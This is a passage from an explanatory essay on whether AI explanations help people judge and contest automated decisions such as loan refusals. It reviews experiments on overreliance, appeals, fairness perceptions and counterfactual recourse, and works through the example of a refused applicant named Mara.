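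This second estimate is uncertain, and its range includes zero. Only 10 of the 74 studies told any participants the correct answers, and none chose at random whom to tell, so those 10 may have differed from the rest in other ways. Bansal and colleagues did tell people judging reviews whether their judgments were right, and explanations still gave no benefit beyond the AI's confidence score. Learning from outcomes is also hard in lending, because a loan officer may wait years to find out whether a borrower defaults and never learns whether an applicant he refused would have repaid.

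### Hiring, nursing and other expert work

Most of these experiments used online workers, who have less knowledge and less at stake than professional users. A hiring experiment published in 2026 came closer to professional work. Hunsicker, Duhl and colleagues, in *Trust the Explanation or my Expectation?*, asked 218 people, 40% of whom had experience as recruiters, to rate six applicants for a job in insurance and finance. Participants saw each CV with an algorithm's estimate of how suitable the applicant was. Three estimates were accurate and three were 40% too low. Half the participants also saw a bar chart showing how five factors, such as grades and language skills, had affected the estimate.

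Participants who saw charts explaining the algorithm's estimates stayed closer to the wrong estimates than those who didn't, even though the charts should have made the mistakes easy to find. One chart showed an applicant's final grade and English counting against them, while the CV on the same page showed an above-average grade and fluent English. When the estimates were accurate, the charts made little difference. The charts also made people feel that they understood the algorithm better. Taking recruiting experience into account did not change the main results. The data come from 2022, but the charts resemble the feature attributions that lenders and employers can still produce.

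*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues, October 2026) tracked the eye movements of 16 hospital staff, 12 of them ward managers or assistant managers, as they accepted or declined an AI system's suggestions for improving a shift plan. In one version, each suggestion came with a brief reason, such as "reduction of overstaffing". With these reasons, the median share of viewing time spent on the plan fell from 71.2% to 63.5%, while the share spent on the advice rose from 18.8% to 23.7%. Staff accepted about as many suggestions with reasons (4.5 out of 6) as without them (4.4).

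Part of this shift is unsurprising, because the reasons gave people more to read. Rollwagen and colleagues suggest that staff also felt less need to check the plan. That might be an efficient use of their time if the advice is good, but a manager who looks less at the plan is less likely to notice a problem that the reasons leave out. The experiment did not measure whether staff made the right decisions.

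A confidence score worked as well as an explanation in Bansal and colleagues' study, but telling people how certain a system is can also mislead them. The hospital staff often misread the shaded bands that showed the uncertainty of staffing forecasts, and the bands lowered the staff's confidence in their decisions from 5.0 to 3.9 on a seven-point scale.

*Unveiling the Hidden Layer* reports that explanations directly made people less likely to take harmful advice. But they also made people trust the AI's competence more and hold it more responsible, and both effects made harmful advice more tempting.

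*Knowing (Not) to Know* reports better results from two experiments with domain experts, who could make each prediction themselves or hand it to an AI. Those who first received an explanation of the AI's overall logic became better judges of their own ability, which led them to delegate more often and more effectively. Because they received this general explanation before they began work, it couldn't act as an argument for any particular answer.

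Experts may also ignore explanations altogether, in which case the explanations cannot reduce either kind of error. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviewed research on professionals such as doctors and social workers and found that they often reject explanations as too technical or irrelevant to their task.

### Explanations written by language models

A language model can explain its answer in fluent prose, which most people find easier to read than a table of SHAP values. But the model writes the explanation as it writes everything else, one likely word after another, and this process doesn't guarantee that the explanation describes how the model reached its answer. The explanation can therefore be plausible, meaning that people find it convincing, without being faithful.

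Suppose a language model recommends refusing Mara's loan application because her income is too low. The officer finds this plausible, and it may be true that her income is low. But if the model would have approved the same application from another postcode, the explanation has left out a factor that decided the case. The officer can't discover this by reading the explanation more carefully. He would have to change the postcode and run the model again.

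Faithfulness matters more for some purposes than others. If a model solves a logic puzzle and writes out a valid proof, the proof establishes the answer however the model found it. But with a refusal, the officer may need to know whether the model used a factor it shouldn't have. Even a faithful explanation doesn't guarantee careful checking. The nurse-scheduling system took each brief reason directly from the staffing problem or rule violation that the change would reduce most, so the reasons were faithful, but the staff still spent less of their time looking at the plan.

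Plausible errors are hard to catch even for people who know the subject. In *Explainable AI Reloaded*, Ehsan and Riedl (2024) describe asking ChatGPT in 2023 to summarise a paper they had helped to write. It invented the authors' names, which was easy to notice. It also gave the paper's framework three dimensions instead of two, and one of the authors nearly missed this. Current models are much better, but rarer errors aren't necessarily easier to notice.

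Experiments with language models have had results similar to the older ones. *The Decision to Verify* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Si and colleagues, in which people who received ChatGPT's explanations were less accurate when ChatGPT was wrong, and another in which people continued to reject good advice even when the model explained it. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports earlier work finding that people notice a model's inconsistent responses more readily than its incorrect ones. A model that is wrong but consistent may therefore be especially persuasive.

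*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) separates the effect of an AI's answer from the effect of its explanation. In one hard task, participants were right 37.0% of the time by themselves and 49.8% of the time after they saw the AI's answer. When they also saw an explanation, their accuracy was 48.8%, but their confidence rose significantly. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so participants could have done much better by copying it, and under-reliance was a serious problem too. On law school admission questions, by contrast, explanations from a language model improved accuracy.

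One way to deal with both problems is to adapt the explanation to the user. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing arguments for the AI's answer when a user's trust is low, on the theory that a sceptical reader will examine them more critically. This approach will be harder to test outside yes-or-no tasks. As *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes, a language model's answer can be partly correct or a matter of opinion, in which case researchers can't simply count how often users accept right and wrong answers.

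### When explanations help

Explanations have improved decisions in many individual experiments. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) lists some of these, including one on stock prices in which explanations made people better at estimating whether the AI's answers were correct, an ability loan officers need. Explanations can also make work easier. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), people working on an optimisation task reported less mental demand and effort when they had explanations, and felt they had performed better.

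Whether an explanation improves a decision depends partly on whether it contains information people don't already have. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two earlier experiments with this in mind. All three kinds of explanation reliably helped people detect deceptive text, which is difficult to do unaided. When people had to judge whether a text was positive or negative, the explanations contained little that people couldn't see for themselves, and accuracy barely changed.

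Explanations are also more useful when they make an answer quick to verify. Suppose a system is wrong in 20 of 100 cases, and a full check takes ten minutes and always finds any error. Checking every case takes 1,000 minutes, or 50 minutes for each error found. If an explanation points to the one document that settles each case, and reading it takes a minute, checking takes only 5 minutes for each error found. Many busy officers might do a one-minute check on every case, though few would do the full check.

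Only some explanations make checking easier. The officer can't check a statement that income lowered Mara's score by 4 points against anything, but he can check the income in her file against her payslips and find the missing €15,000. Ehsan and Riedl similarly suggest that a language model could break a difficult question into smaller ones whose answers the user can judge more easily. They cite research which found that challenging a model with further questions helped people decide whether to trust its answer.

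An easy check helps only if people make it. The participants in the hiring experiment had the CVs in front of them and could have compared them with the charts in seconds. One way to encourage checking is to make people commit to a judgement first, as Buçinca and colleagues did. A lender could have the officer enter Mara's income from her payslips before he sees the system's recommendation, so that he finds the discrepancy before reading any argument for refusing her.

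## How do explanations affect people who have been refused?

The loan officer reads an explanation while he can still change the decision, but Mara reads hers after the lender has refused her. She can accept the refusal, apply again later or contest it, and the explanation may affect which she chooses. If it informs her, she will be more likely to contest a mistaken refusal and less likely to contest a correct one. If it merely calms her, she will be less likely to contest either.

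Researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin found that explanations make people less inclined to appeal. They announced the results in a November 2026 press release, ResponseSource's *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions*. The researchers asked 859 UK adults to imagine that a court had ruled against them with the help of AI. Some read how the AI worked, some read how it had reached its recommendation, and the rest read no explanation. Cognitive trust, or confidence that the process was reliable, was 2.82 on a seven-point scale without an explanation and 4.22 with one. Affective trust, which is more emotional, rose from 2.72 to 3.60. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 without an explanation to 4.46 among people who read how the AI worked and 4.33 among those who read how it had reached its recommendation.

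A general explanation of the AI reduced people's intention to appeal almost as much as an explanation of the recommendation itself, although a general explanation does little to help people judge whether a particular ruling is right. The researchers found that feeling respected accounted for 61 to 72% of the relationship between explanations and trust, but a false explanation could also make people feel respected. The press release gives no group sizes. It also doesn't indicate whether the imagined ruling was correct, so the fall in intended appeals could be good or bad.

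### Empty reasons and real ones

*Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap* (Henning and Langenbach, 2024) tested whether an empty explanation works as well as a real one, as it would if people responded only to the courtesy of being given one. Each of the 4,250 participants, all in Germany, read three official letters refusing an asylum seeker's request to move closer to his sister, a place in bilingual daycare for a child, and a student's application for a master's degree. Some participants read letters without reasons. Others read that the authority had followed the "applicable regulations", or read the general rule, either alone or with a reason specific to the case. In the daycare letter, the specific reason was either a cause (the centres the mother had chosen were full) or a counterfactual (she could have had a place if she had considered centres further away).

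When a computer had made the decision, the empty sentence about regulations raised fairness ratings by 0.30 points on a seven-point scale, and the general rule raised them by 0.48. The two specific reasons, the counterfactual and the cause, raised them by 1.10 and 1.22, about four times as much as the empty sentence. Without a specific reason, participants rated automated decisions about half a point less fair than human ones. Giving one reduced that gap to about 0.2 points.

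So the content of an explanation affects at least how fair a decision seems. But the participants couldn't check any of the reasons, so a letter that falsely claimed the daycare centres were full would have looked exactly like a true one.

Zehtabi, Pozanco and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Explanations of Centralized Multi-agent Optimization Solutions*, measured people's desire to complain. A contrastive explanation shows why a result is better than the one the person wanted. In one example, Alice asks why a shared storage space has no room for her bed. The computer recalculates with her bed included and finds that it would have to remove Bob's. Bob values his bed at 4 and Alice values hers at 2, so the swap would make the group worse off by 2.

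The experiment involved 207 computer science students and four tasks: filling a shared store, assigning jobs, seating wedding guests and planning delivery routes. The students first saw a result that was very bad for them. In the storage task, their desire to complain averaged 4.32 on a five-point scale. It was 4.11 among students who then read "Sorry, this is what the algorithm generated", 3.79 among those who learned only how much the group would lose, and 2.97 among those who saw who would lose what. In the other three tasks, contrastive explanations also reduced the desire to complain significantly more than the apology did.

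These students had good reason to complain less, because every result was the best one available by the system's measure. But the method would justify results in the same way if the measure were bad. If the system had wrongly recorded that Alice valued her bed at 2 when she valued it at 6, its explanation would still have been that including the bed would lose the group 2 points. Zehtabi and colleagues did not test any wrong decisions, so their experiment can't show whether students would have noticed one.

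### Disappointed students

The people in these experiments had nothing to lose, but Kizilcec (2016), in *How Much Information?*, studied 103 students who were receiving real grades for an essay in an online course. Other students had marked each essay, and an algorithm had adjusted the marks to correct for harsh or careless markers. One group saw only their final grade, a second also read a description of the adjustment, and a third also saw their original marks and how the algorithm had changed them.

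Trust depended on the explanation only among students whose grade was more than two points below the one they had given themselves. On a scale from 0 to 6, their trust averaged 3.02 with no explanation and 3.72 with the description, but only 2.77 when they also saw the marks. Each group had only 30 to 39 students before Kizilcec separated out the disappointed ones.

The description mentioned "an expectation maximization algorithm with a prior for class grades", which few students could have evaluated, and stated that the adjustment corrected for bias. Kizilcec suggests that the extra figures confused students or drew their attention back to the disappointing result, and he recommends giving people neither too little information nor too much. That advice is sensible if the goal is trust, but a student who discovers that one marker gave her a much lower mark than the others may have good reason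 to trust the grade less. The experiment didn't test whether the grades were accurate, so it can't show whether the extra information misled students or helped them.

In *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a program that rated the mood of a person's writing and could highlight the words behind its rating. The highlighting reassured people who thought the program was behaving oddly, but it made people who thought it was working well less confident in it, because they noticed its errors. If this pattern holds for loans, applicants who are surprised by a refusal may be especially easy to reassure.

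The form of an explanation may matter less than whether people can compare it with others. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues, 2018), 325 people online judged invented decisions about loans, promotions, car insurance and frozen bank accounts. Each person who received explanations saw only one of four kinds: the influence of each input, the changes that would have altered the result, a similar past case, or statistics about people like the applicant. The kind of explanation made little difference to how just the decisions seemed. But another 65 people, who saw all four kinds for the same applicant, rated decisions explained by a similar past case as less just, especially compared with decisions explained by the changes that would have altered the result.

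In interviews with 19 people, Binns and colleagues found one reason for this preference. One participant thought a lender was right to reject an applicant because it also told him how much more income he needed or how much less to borrow. Information about what to do next can make a refusal seem fairer, even though it doesn't show that the refusal was justified. Participants were judging decisions about other people, and had no option to appeal.

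### A sexist refusal

Researchers can only test whether explanations help people notice an injustice if their experiment contains one. *Some Critical and Ethical Perspectives on the Empirical Turn of AI Interpretability* (John-Mathews, 2021) describes such an experiment with 800 people. John-Mathews uses the term "denunciatory power" for an explanation's capacity to reveal an unethical decision to the person reading it.

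He trained two models on 1,000 German credit records and found a woman whom his algorithm refused but would have accepted as a man. Participants imagined applying for a loan with her characteristics: she wanted €1,500 over 26 months, had worked for 5 years and owned a car. For half of them, the model used gender, and "female" appeared in the list of facts it had considered. For the other half, it did not use gender and the list omitted it. Within each half, groups of 100 received one of four explanations:

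- no explanation beyond the list of facts
- the full points system, which gave men 39 points and women 37
- a bar chart of Shapley values, the attributions that SHAP calculates
- two counterfactuals, one about the amount of the loan and one about its length

The counterfactuals were identical in both halves of the experiment, and they left out gender because an applicant can't act on it. According to one, the algorithm would have accepted the applicant if she had asked for €3,000 to €4,000, at least twice what she wanted. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) points out that contesting is about a decision already made, whereas advice like this is about the next application.

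John-Mathews measured how fair and trustworthy participants found the decision, whether they criticised it in a comment, and whether they wanted to contest it. He gives no results for participants who got no explanation of the decision that ignored gender.

| Explanation | Negative comments: gender ignored | Negative comments: gender used | Wish to contest: gender ignored | Wish to contest: gender used |
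|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 55% | – | 58% |
| Points system | 35% | 51% | 39% | 55% |
| Shapley chart | 44% | 55% | 43% | 66% |
| Counterfactuals | 39% | 38% | 20% | 37% |

With counterfactuals, the sexist decision drew no more criticism than the non-sexist one. John-Mathews concludes that only the Shapley chart had significant denunciatory power, because people who saw it rated the sexist decision as less fair and less trustworthy. But his figures show that with the points system, the sexism also made a significant difference to negative comments (p = 0.02; if the sexism had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time).

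Among people who faced the sexist decision, 38% of those who saw counterfactuals criticised it, compared with 55% of those who saw no explanation (p = 0.016). Both groups had seen "female" in the list of facts, so the counterfactuals seem to have made people less critical of something they could already see. Fewer people who saw counterfactuals wanted to contest the decision (37%, compared with 58% of those who saw no explanation), but this difference was not significant (p = 0.1).

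There are several reasons for caution. Of the 12 comparisons with the group that had no explanation, only the one for comments was significant. If none of the explanations had an effect and the 12 comparisons were independent, there would still be about an 18% chance of at least one result this strong. The p-value for contesting is puzzling, since a fall from 58% to 37% between two groups of 100 should give about 0.003. Perhaps fewer people answered that question, or the test used their ratings on the original five-point scale instead of these percentages. John-Mathews counted every kind of criticism, including comments about the applicant's income, so the figures don't show how many people noticed the sexism.

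The points system was a poor test of a readable model. The loan required more than 210 points, and the applicant was told she had 201, so the 2 points she lost for being a woman would not have changed the result. That total also left out gender. Her points on the list actually added up to 243, enough for the loan.

Some people noticed the sexism more readily than others. Among people who saw the points system or the chart, 33% of women wanted to contest the decision when the model ignored gender, and 61% did when it used gender. For men, the shares were 49% and 60%, not a significant difference. Among people with higher education, the share rose from 47% to 78%, but among those without, it rose only from 32% to 36%. People without higher education also more often criticised the algorithm in general terms, for instance as inhuman, rather than for how it had treated the applicant. John-Mathews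 worries that if institutions rely on individuals to spot injustice, they will protect less educated people least.

In a pilot for *A Study on Fairness and Trust Perceptions in Automated Decision Making* (2021), participants who knew more about AI rated an automated process and its explanations as fairer and more trustworthy, so knowledge doesn't always make people more critical. Knowing about AI is different from having a degree, and an expert may accept ordinary automated decisions but still object to a sexist one.

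### What a fall in appeals can mean

A drop in appeals is good if the decisions were right. A person who understands why she lost can avoid the cost and worry of a hopeless appeal, and the court has more time for other people. Few people would want to make an appeal they knew was hopeless, even though on some theories of procedural justice it would still have value.

If the decisions were wrong, a drop in appeals is harmful. A person who doesn't appeal loses something she should have had, and the institution is less likely to discover a mistake that may affect others too. Believing a wrong decision can do further damage. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, found that people who saw erroneous algorithmic scores about themselves shifted their behaviour towards what the scores predicted.

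Suppose a lender tries two explanations and one in ten of its refusals is wrong.

| Share of refused applicants who appeal | No explanation | Explanation A | Explanation B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly refused | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| Wrongly refused | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| All refused applicants | 50% | 34% | 30% |

Both explanations reduce appeals by a similar amount overall, but Explanation A prompts more of the wrongly refused applicants to appeal, while Explanation B discourages them. A lender that looked only at the bottom row would think B was slightly better.

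### Would companies choose the explanation that reveals least?

John-Mathews thinks companies would choose explanations that reveal little, even if they had no intention of hiding anything. Companies increasingly choose explanations by testing them on users, and complaints are bad for business. In his experiment, counterfactual explanations were the only kind that significantly reduced negative reactions to a sexist decision, and they also revealed the least about it. A company that kept whichever explanation drew the least criticism would therefore choose the counterfactuals.

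The experiment measured how applicants reacted, not how companies choose explanations. Some companies would plausibly count fewer complaints as an improvement. Zehtabi and colleagues, three of whom worked at J.P. Morgan, set out to show that their explanations reduced the desire to complain. But a research goal is weak evidence of how a bank would treat its customers, and the law may limit which explanations it can choose.

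A company would also be unlikely to test explanations only on people it had treated unjustly. Among John-Mathews's participants whose gender the model did not use, the points system drew the fewest negative comments, at 35%, although the difference from the counterfactuals could be due to chance. The counterfactuals did best only on the wish to contest, at 20%. So a company that tested on ordinary refusals might choose either one, depending on whether it counted negative comments or the wish to contest.

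The argument is strongest when many refusals are wrong, as the invented lender shows. If one refusal in ten is wrong, Explanation A leads to only 4 percentage points more appeals than B, and a lender might accept that in order to find its mistakes. If half the refusals were wrong, 50% of applicants would appeal after A, as many as with no explanation, while still 30% would appeal after B. Choosing explanations by the number of appeals therefore does the most harm where the system makes the most mistakes. This supports a weaker version of John-Mathews's conclusion: companies that choose this way have an incentive to pick unrevealing explanations, but won't always do so.

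He proposes two remedies. Regulators could define what an explanation must contain and have auditors check systems without relying on users' reactions. Or companies could use simulated injustices to test explanations on people of different backgrounds, and choose the explanations that help people notice the injustice.

### An experiment that could separate informing from calming

Researchers could give each participant an invented applicant's file, including payslips, and pay a bonus if the applicant gets the loan. Half the participants, chosen at random, would get an applicant who really falls short of the required score. The others would get one who qualifies, but whose second job is missing from the lender's records, as in Mara's case. The lender would refuse every applicant.

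The researchers would also randomly assign each participant to receive no explanation, an empty one, a counterfactual, or the reasons for the refusal along with the figures the lender used. Participants could then pay a small fee to appeal, and would win only if the refusal was wrong. The researchers would count appeals against correct and wrong refusals separately and record the grounds for each appeal. An explanation that informs people should reduce only appeals against correct refusals, while one that merely calms them should reduce appeals against wrong refusals too.

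An unfair rule, such as a penalty for women, would need its own version of the experiment.

The experiment would need about 2,100 people, half as many as Henning and Langenbach recruited. They would be split into eight groups, one for each combination of four explanations and two kinds of refusal. With about 260 people in each group, the experiment would have an 80% chance of detecting that an explanation reduced appeals by 17 percentage points more for one kind of refusal than for the other.

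People with a real case may still behave differently from people playing for a bonus. For UK justice, the Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found no study of how an AI-assisted process affected the people whose cases went through it. A court that already used such a system could vary its explanations at random and have independent reviewers re-examine a sample of its decisions. The sample would have to include decisions that nobody appealed, because an explanation that only calms people would leave mistakes in those decisions undiscovered.

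## Can an explanation help someone obtain a different decision?

In John-Mathews's experiment, counterfactuals did little to reveal a sexist refusal. But they can tell a refused loan applicant what to change before she applies again. If she can make the change and it gets her the loan, she has recourse.

### Finding the cheapest change

Finding recourse is an optimisation problem. The computer searches through the ways an applicant could change and picks the cheapest one that the model would accept. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, write the problem as

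minimise cost(a; x), subject to f(x + a) = +1 and a ∈ A(x)

Here x is the list of facts about the applicant and a is a list of changes to those facts. The model f returns +1 when it accepts an applicant, and A(x) is the set of changes possible for that applicant. For example, Mara can repay debt, but she can't become younger.

The answer depends on how the computer measures cost. Wachter and colleagues use the distance between the real applicant x and a hypothetical one, x′:

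d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

MADₖ is the median absolute deviation of input k, a measure of how far a typical applicant is from the median. Suppose it is €15,000 for income, 2 years for time in the job and €10,000 for debt. Earning €15,000 more is a distance of 1, staying 3 more years is 1.5 and clearing the debt is 2, so the recommendation is to earn more. Because the formula adds up the changes without squaring them, it tends to favour changing only one or two inputs, which makes the advice easier to follow.

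Wachter and colleagues showed how much the choice of distance measure matters, using a network that predicted law students' grades. They asked what would have had to be different about each student for the network to predict an average grade. With ordinary squared distances, the computer mostly changed students' earlier grades, and it gave one student a target of 8.4 on a scale that normally stops at 4. With the formula above, it kept earlier grades the same and changed entrance exam scores. For Black students it also changed their race, which is useful evidence of bias but not something a student can act on.

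Ustun and colleagues exclude such changes through A(x), and they measure the difficulty of the remaining changes in percentiles. On one of their measures, a score of 0.25 means that the applicant must move at least one input by 25 percentiles or more. Another treats changes near the top as harder, so rising from the 90th to the 95th percentile of income counts as over six times as difficult as rising from the 50th to the 55th. For linear models, their method can also prove that a person has no recourse. On data about 30,000 credit card customers, models with nearly the same accuracy differed in how many people they left without recourse. One cause was an input that recorded whether someone had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. A lender could create recourse by changing the model's input to record only recent defaults.

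### Mara follows the advice

Suppose the lender tells Mara that she would have got the loan with €15,000 more income. She takes a new job that pays €55,000. But her years in the job fall to 0, so she scores 22 + 0 − 6 = 16, and the lender refuses her again. If she had stayed in her old job for two more years and repaid €10,000 of her debt, she would have scored 16 + 8 − 3 = 21 and got the loan.

The lender's statement was true, because €15,000 more with nothing else changed would have brought her to 20. Barocas and colleagues use a very similar case to show that inputs don't map neatly onto actions. Mara could earn more by changing jobs, getting a raise or working longer hours, and these affect her score differently. A raise of €10,000 would be enough if it came in a year, because the extra year adds 2 points. A new job would have to pay €25,000 more to get her the loan immediately. €15,000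 is the right figure only if her present employer starts paying her that much more now.

Such advice also assumes that the data can be used to put euros and years on a common scale. A rival lender might use the same formula but have applicants who differ less in income (a median absolute deviation of €10,000) and more in time in the job (4 years). Earning €15,000 more would then be a distance of 1.5 and staying 3 more years a distance of 0.75, so this lender would tell Mara to wait. Neither lender has measured how hard it would be for Mara to find better-paid work.

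A third assumption is that the rest of the applicant's life doesn't matter. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a man who wants a new job for its health insurance and is unlikely to stay in his current one just to improve his credit application. For Mara, changing jobs might even be better. After two years with her new employer she would score 20, so she would get the loan about as soon as if she had stayed, while earning €15,000 more each year. But she could plan for this only if she knew that the lender counted her years in the job. Ustun and colleagues suggest listing the undisclosed inputs that an applicant must not change, or adding a safety margin to the advice. A margin of 4 points would have covered Mara's lost years, but it would have raised her target from €55,000 to €65,000.

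Finally, the advice assumes that the model is stable, monotonic and binary. Lenders regularly retrain their models, so the target may change while an applicant is working towards it. A model that isn't monotonic might score people with two to four years in a job higher than those with five or more, and someone who waited too long would then miss the target. Lenders set interest rates as well as approving or rejecting applications, so an applicant who learns how to qualify for an expensive loan may learn nothing about how to qualify for a cheap one.

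### From targets to actions

Counterfactuals show people what would need to be different but not how to bring that about, according to earlier work cited in *Effort-Centric Fairness in Lending Decisions* (2026). Causal recourse tries to fill this gap by modelling how a person's circumstances affect one another. If Mara's lender used such a model, it could predict that changing employer would reduce her years in the job to 0, and so avoid recommending that change.

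*Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema and colleagues, 2025) compares three methods that each search for the easiest option meeting a condition.

| Method | What it searches for | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | A new set of facts, x′ | The model accepts x′ |
| Causal recourse | An action, a | After a and its side effects, the model accepts the person with probability of at least t |
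| Improvement-focused causal recourse | An action, a | After a and its side effects, the person is really qualified with probability of at least t |

Causal methods require knowledge of what affects what, and Wachter and colleagues left causal models out partly because accurate ones are hard to build and to explain to lay people. They also had a different use in mind, which was checking a file for mistakes. Someone doing this can treat each entry separately, since an error in Mara's recorded income wouldn't alter her recorded years in the job. This reasoning doesn't cover an applicant who acts on a counterfactual, because a real change in one of her circumstances can affect others.

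### Improving and gaming

Improvement makes a person better qualified, while gaming raises only the score. In König and colleagues' main example, a company's model favours software engineers who have a master's degree or a lot of activity on GitHub, a website where programmers share code. Studying for the degree makes people better engineers. GitHub activity results from skill, but applicants can fake it with a tool that posts automatically every day. Mara could similarly borrow €20,000 from her sister to clear her recorded debt. If the lender couldn't see the family loan, she would score 20 but be no more able to repay.

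Gaming can also make the advice useless to everyone who follows it. If many applicants fake their GitHub activity, the company's next model will learn to ignore it, and the company will reject people who followed its advice. König and colleagues simulated this by retraining models on data in which a third of the cases came from people who had acted on the advice. In a simulation based on college admissions data, the acceptance rate of people who had followed counterfactuals or ordinary causal recourse fell by nearly 80%. Improvement-focused advice remained useful in every simulation. The difference would probably be smaller in practice, because König and colleagues deliberately made gaming easier than improving.

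Whether gaming a model is wrong depends on whether its criteria are fair. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano (2020), in *The philosophical basis of algorithmic recourse*, discuss a Black job-seeker who changes his name so that employers will take his CV seriously. His name has nothing to do with how well he would do the job, so this counts as gaming, but they think it may be justified because the system is unfair.

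### What people can actually change

Ustun and colleagues treat opening a savings account as something an applicant can do. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano reply that an undocumented immigrant may be unable to open one. They also point out that changes can be possible separately but not together. For example, someone who goes back to university may have to take on debt.

In *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, Budde, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) measured how much such limits matter. They used artificial loan applicants modelled on German credit data, with four inputs that people might change: income, savings, loan amount and loan duration. When everyone could change all four, an exhaustive search found realistic recourse for 96% of refused applicants. The share fell to 80% when each person could change only three, chosen at random, to 54% with two, and to 22% with one.

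A faster method, which uses neural networks to produce recommendations for many people at once, still found a successful change for 84% of people who could alter only one input. But only 26% of all its recommendations under that limit led to a combination of facts at least as likely as the person's current one. Software can therefore report a high success rate by recommending changes that hardly anyone could make. Budde and colleagues simulated the limits on what people could change, so their figures don't show how many real applicants lack recourse.

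Recourse can also be harder for some groups than others. Ustun and colleagues trained one credit model on people of all ages and another without anyone under 35. To be approved, the median young adult had to move some input by at least 14 percentiles under the first model and at least 66 under the second. In another test, the difficulty of recourse differed between men and women with similar predicted risk, although the model didn't use gender. *Fairness in Algorithmic Recourse Through the Lens of Substantive Equality of Opportunity* (2024) cites a finding that a fair model doesn't guarantee fair recourse. For instance, a lender might refuse 30% of men and 30% of women, but if the refused men typically fall 2 points short and the refused women 8, the women have to raise their scores by much more.

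One response is to ask people what they can change. For *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), researchers worked out how much weight each participant gave to different inputs, then showed them pairs of recommendations for invented credit refusals, one standard and one personalised. Only two participants preferred the standard recommendation in most cases. But participants only had to choose between recommendations, which is much easier than carrying one out, for example by earning more.

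Mansi, Kim and Riedl (2026), in *Evaluating Actionability in Explainable AI*, studied a wider range of responses by interviewing nine doctors and five teachers about imaginary AI recommendations. They catalogued 60 actions that depended on 12 kinds of information. Many took place away from the computer, such as calling a pharmacist or speaking to a student's carer. A refused applicant has fewer options than these professionals, who have colleagues to call and the authority to depart from a recommendation. Barocas and colleagues propose following applicants over time to find out how people in similar positions have gone from refusal to acceptance.

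### Should the lender have to keep its word?

Wachter and colleagues suggest that a lender could agree by contract to accept anyone who meets the conditions of a counterfactual within a set period. Barocas and colleagues discuss a stronger version, in which the law would treat a counterfactual as a promise even if the model had since changed.

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano take two possible rules from criminal law. The first follows the American ban on retroactive laws and would keep the advice valid forever or until a stated expiry date. The second follows the European principle that the milder law applies, and would hold the applicant to the easier of the old and new standards. Suppose the lender told Mara to stay two more years and repay €10,000, then raised the required score to 22. Her score of 21 would still be enough under either rule. If the lender instead lowered the requirement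 to 18, the European rule would let her qualify as soon as she reached 18.

A binding promise would also have helped Mara when she changed jobs. If the lender had promised her a loan once she earned €55,000, with no other conditions, it would have owed her one despite her score of 16. Because the lender knew the formula and would have borne the consequences of incomplete advice, it would have had a good reason to tell her that her years in the job also counted.

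Such a promise would be risky for the lender. In a recession, people who meet an old target may default more often than the lender expected, and the lender could also lose money on applicants who meet the target by gaming it. Lenders might respond by setting short deadlines or very demanding targets. But a promise costs them much less if the recommended change makes people more likely to repay, so they have an incentive to recommend changes that do.

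### Does recourse give people agency?

Venkatasubramanian and Alfano argue that people need recourse to plan their lives. Someone may want a loan to buy a car, the car to reach a better job, and the job to support a family, so a refusal can upset the whole plan. They cite a New Jersey study in which 42% of people whose driving licences had been suspended reported losing their jobs.

They draw on the philosopher Philip Pettit's idea of robust goods, which provide a benefit in many possible situations as well as the present one. A friend, for example, is someone who would still be on your side if circumstances changed. They argue that recourse is similar because its value lies in knowing that you could get an unfavourable decision reversed if you ever received one. Without that confidence, people have little reason to make long-term plans. For readers who put dignity before good consequences,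 they add a Kantian argument that respecting people means respecting their ability to choose goals and direct their own lives.

By this standard, Mara must be able to rely on the advice she gets, not just find that it happens to work. This favours binding promises. The change must also be within her reach. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano would have lenders limit how demanding a change can be and warn applicants when even the least demanding option exceeds that limit. *From Explanation to Recommendation* similarly treats recourse as a problem of recommendation, and evaluates it using the capability approach, a theory concerned with what people are really able to do and be.

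An explanation can only partly help someone obtain a different decision. *Conceptualizing the Relationship between AI Explanations and User Agency* (Adenuga and Dodge, 2023) describes agency as a process in which a person thinks ahead, acts and observes the result. An explanation can start this process by helping the person think ahead. The paper lists four things that affect how much control someone has: whether relevant actions exist, whether those actions affect the outcome, whether the person can predict the effect, and whether she can trace its cause. Mara could change jobs, and doing so affected her score. But she couldn't predict that she would still fall short, and unless the lender told her about her lost years, she couldn't find out why.

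Adenuga and Dodge also warn that researchers have no direct measure of how much agency people have. Questionnaires measure only how much control people feel they have, and some door-close buttons in lifts give people that feeling without doing anything. Recourse can at least be tested more strictly, by checking whether people who follow the advice get the loan.

Ustun and colleagues define recourse as getting the desired outcome from a fixed model, so it leaves the original decision unquestioned and requires the applicant to change. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano therefore distinguish recourse in this narrow sense from an appeal against a decision based on faulty data, and they want every recommendation to mention both.

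Their wording covers errors in the file, such as Mara's missing second job, but the rule may be unfair even when the file is accurate. For example, a woman may have just returned to work after several years of caring for her children. The lender might correctly tell her that three years in her new job would get her the loan, and grant it when she had completed them, without ever having to justify why time in the job should count so much.

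## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

To contest her refusal, Mara needs evidence that the lender got it wrong, and an explanation might provide some.

### The steps of a challenge

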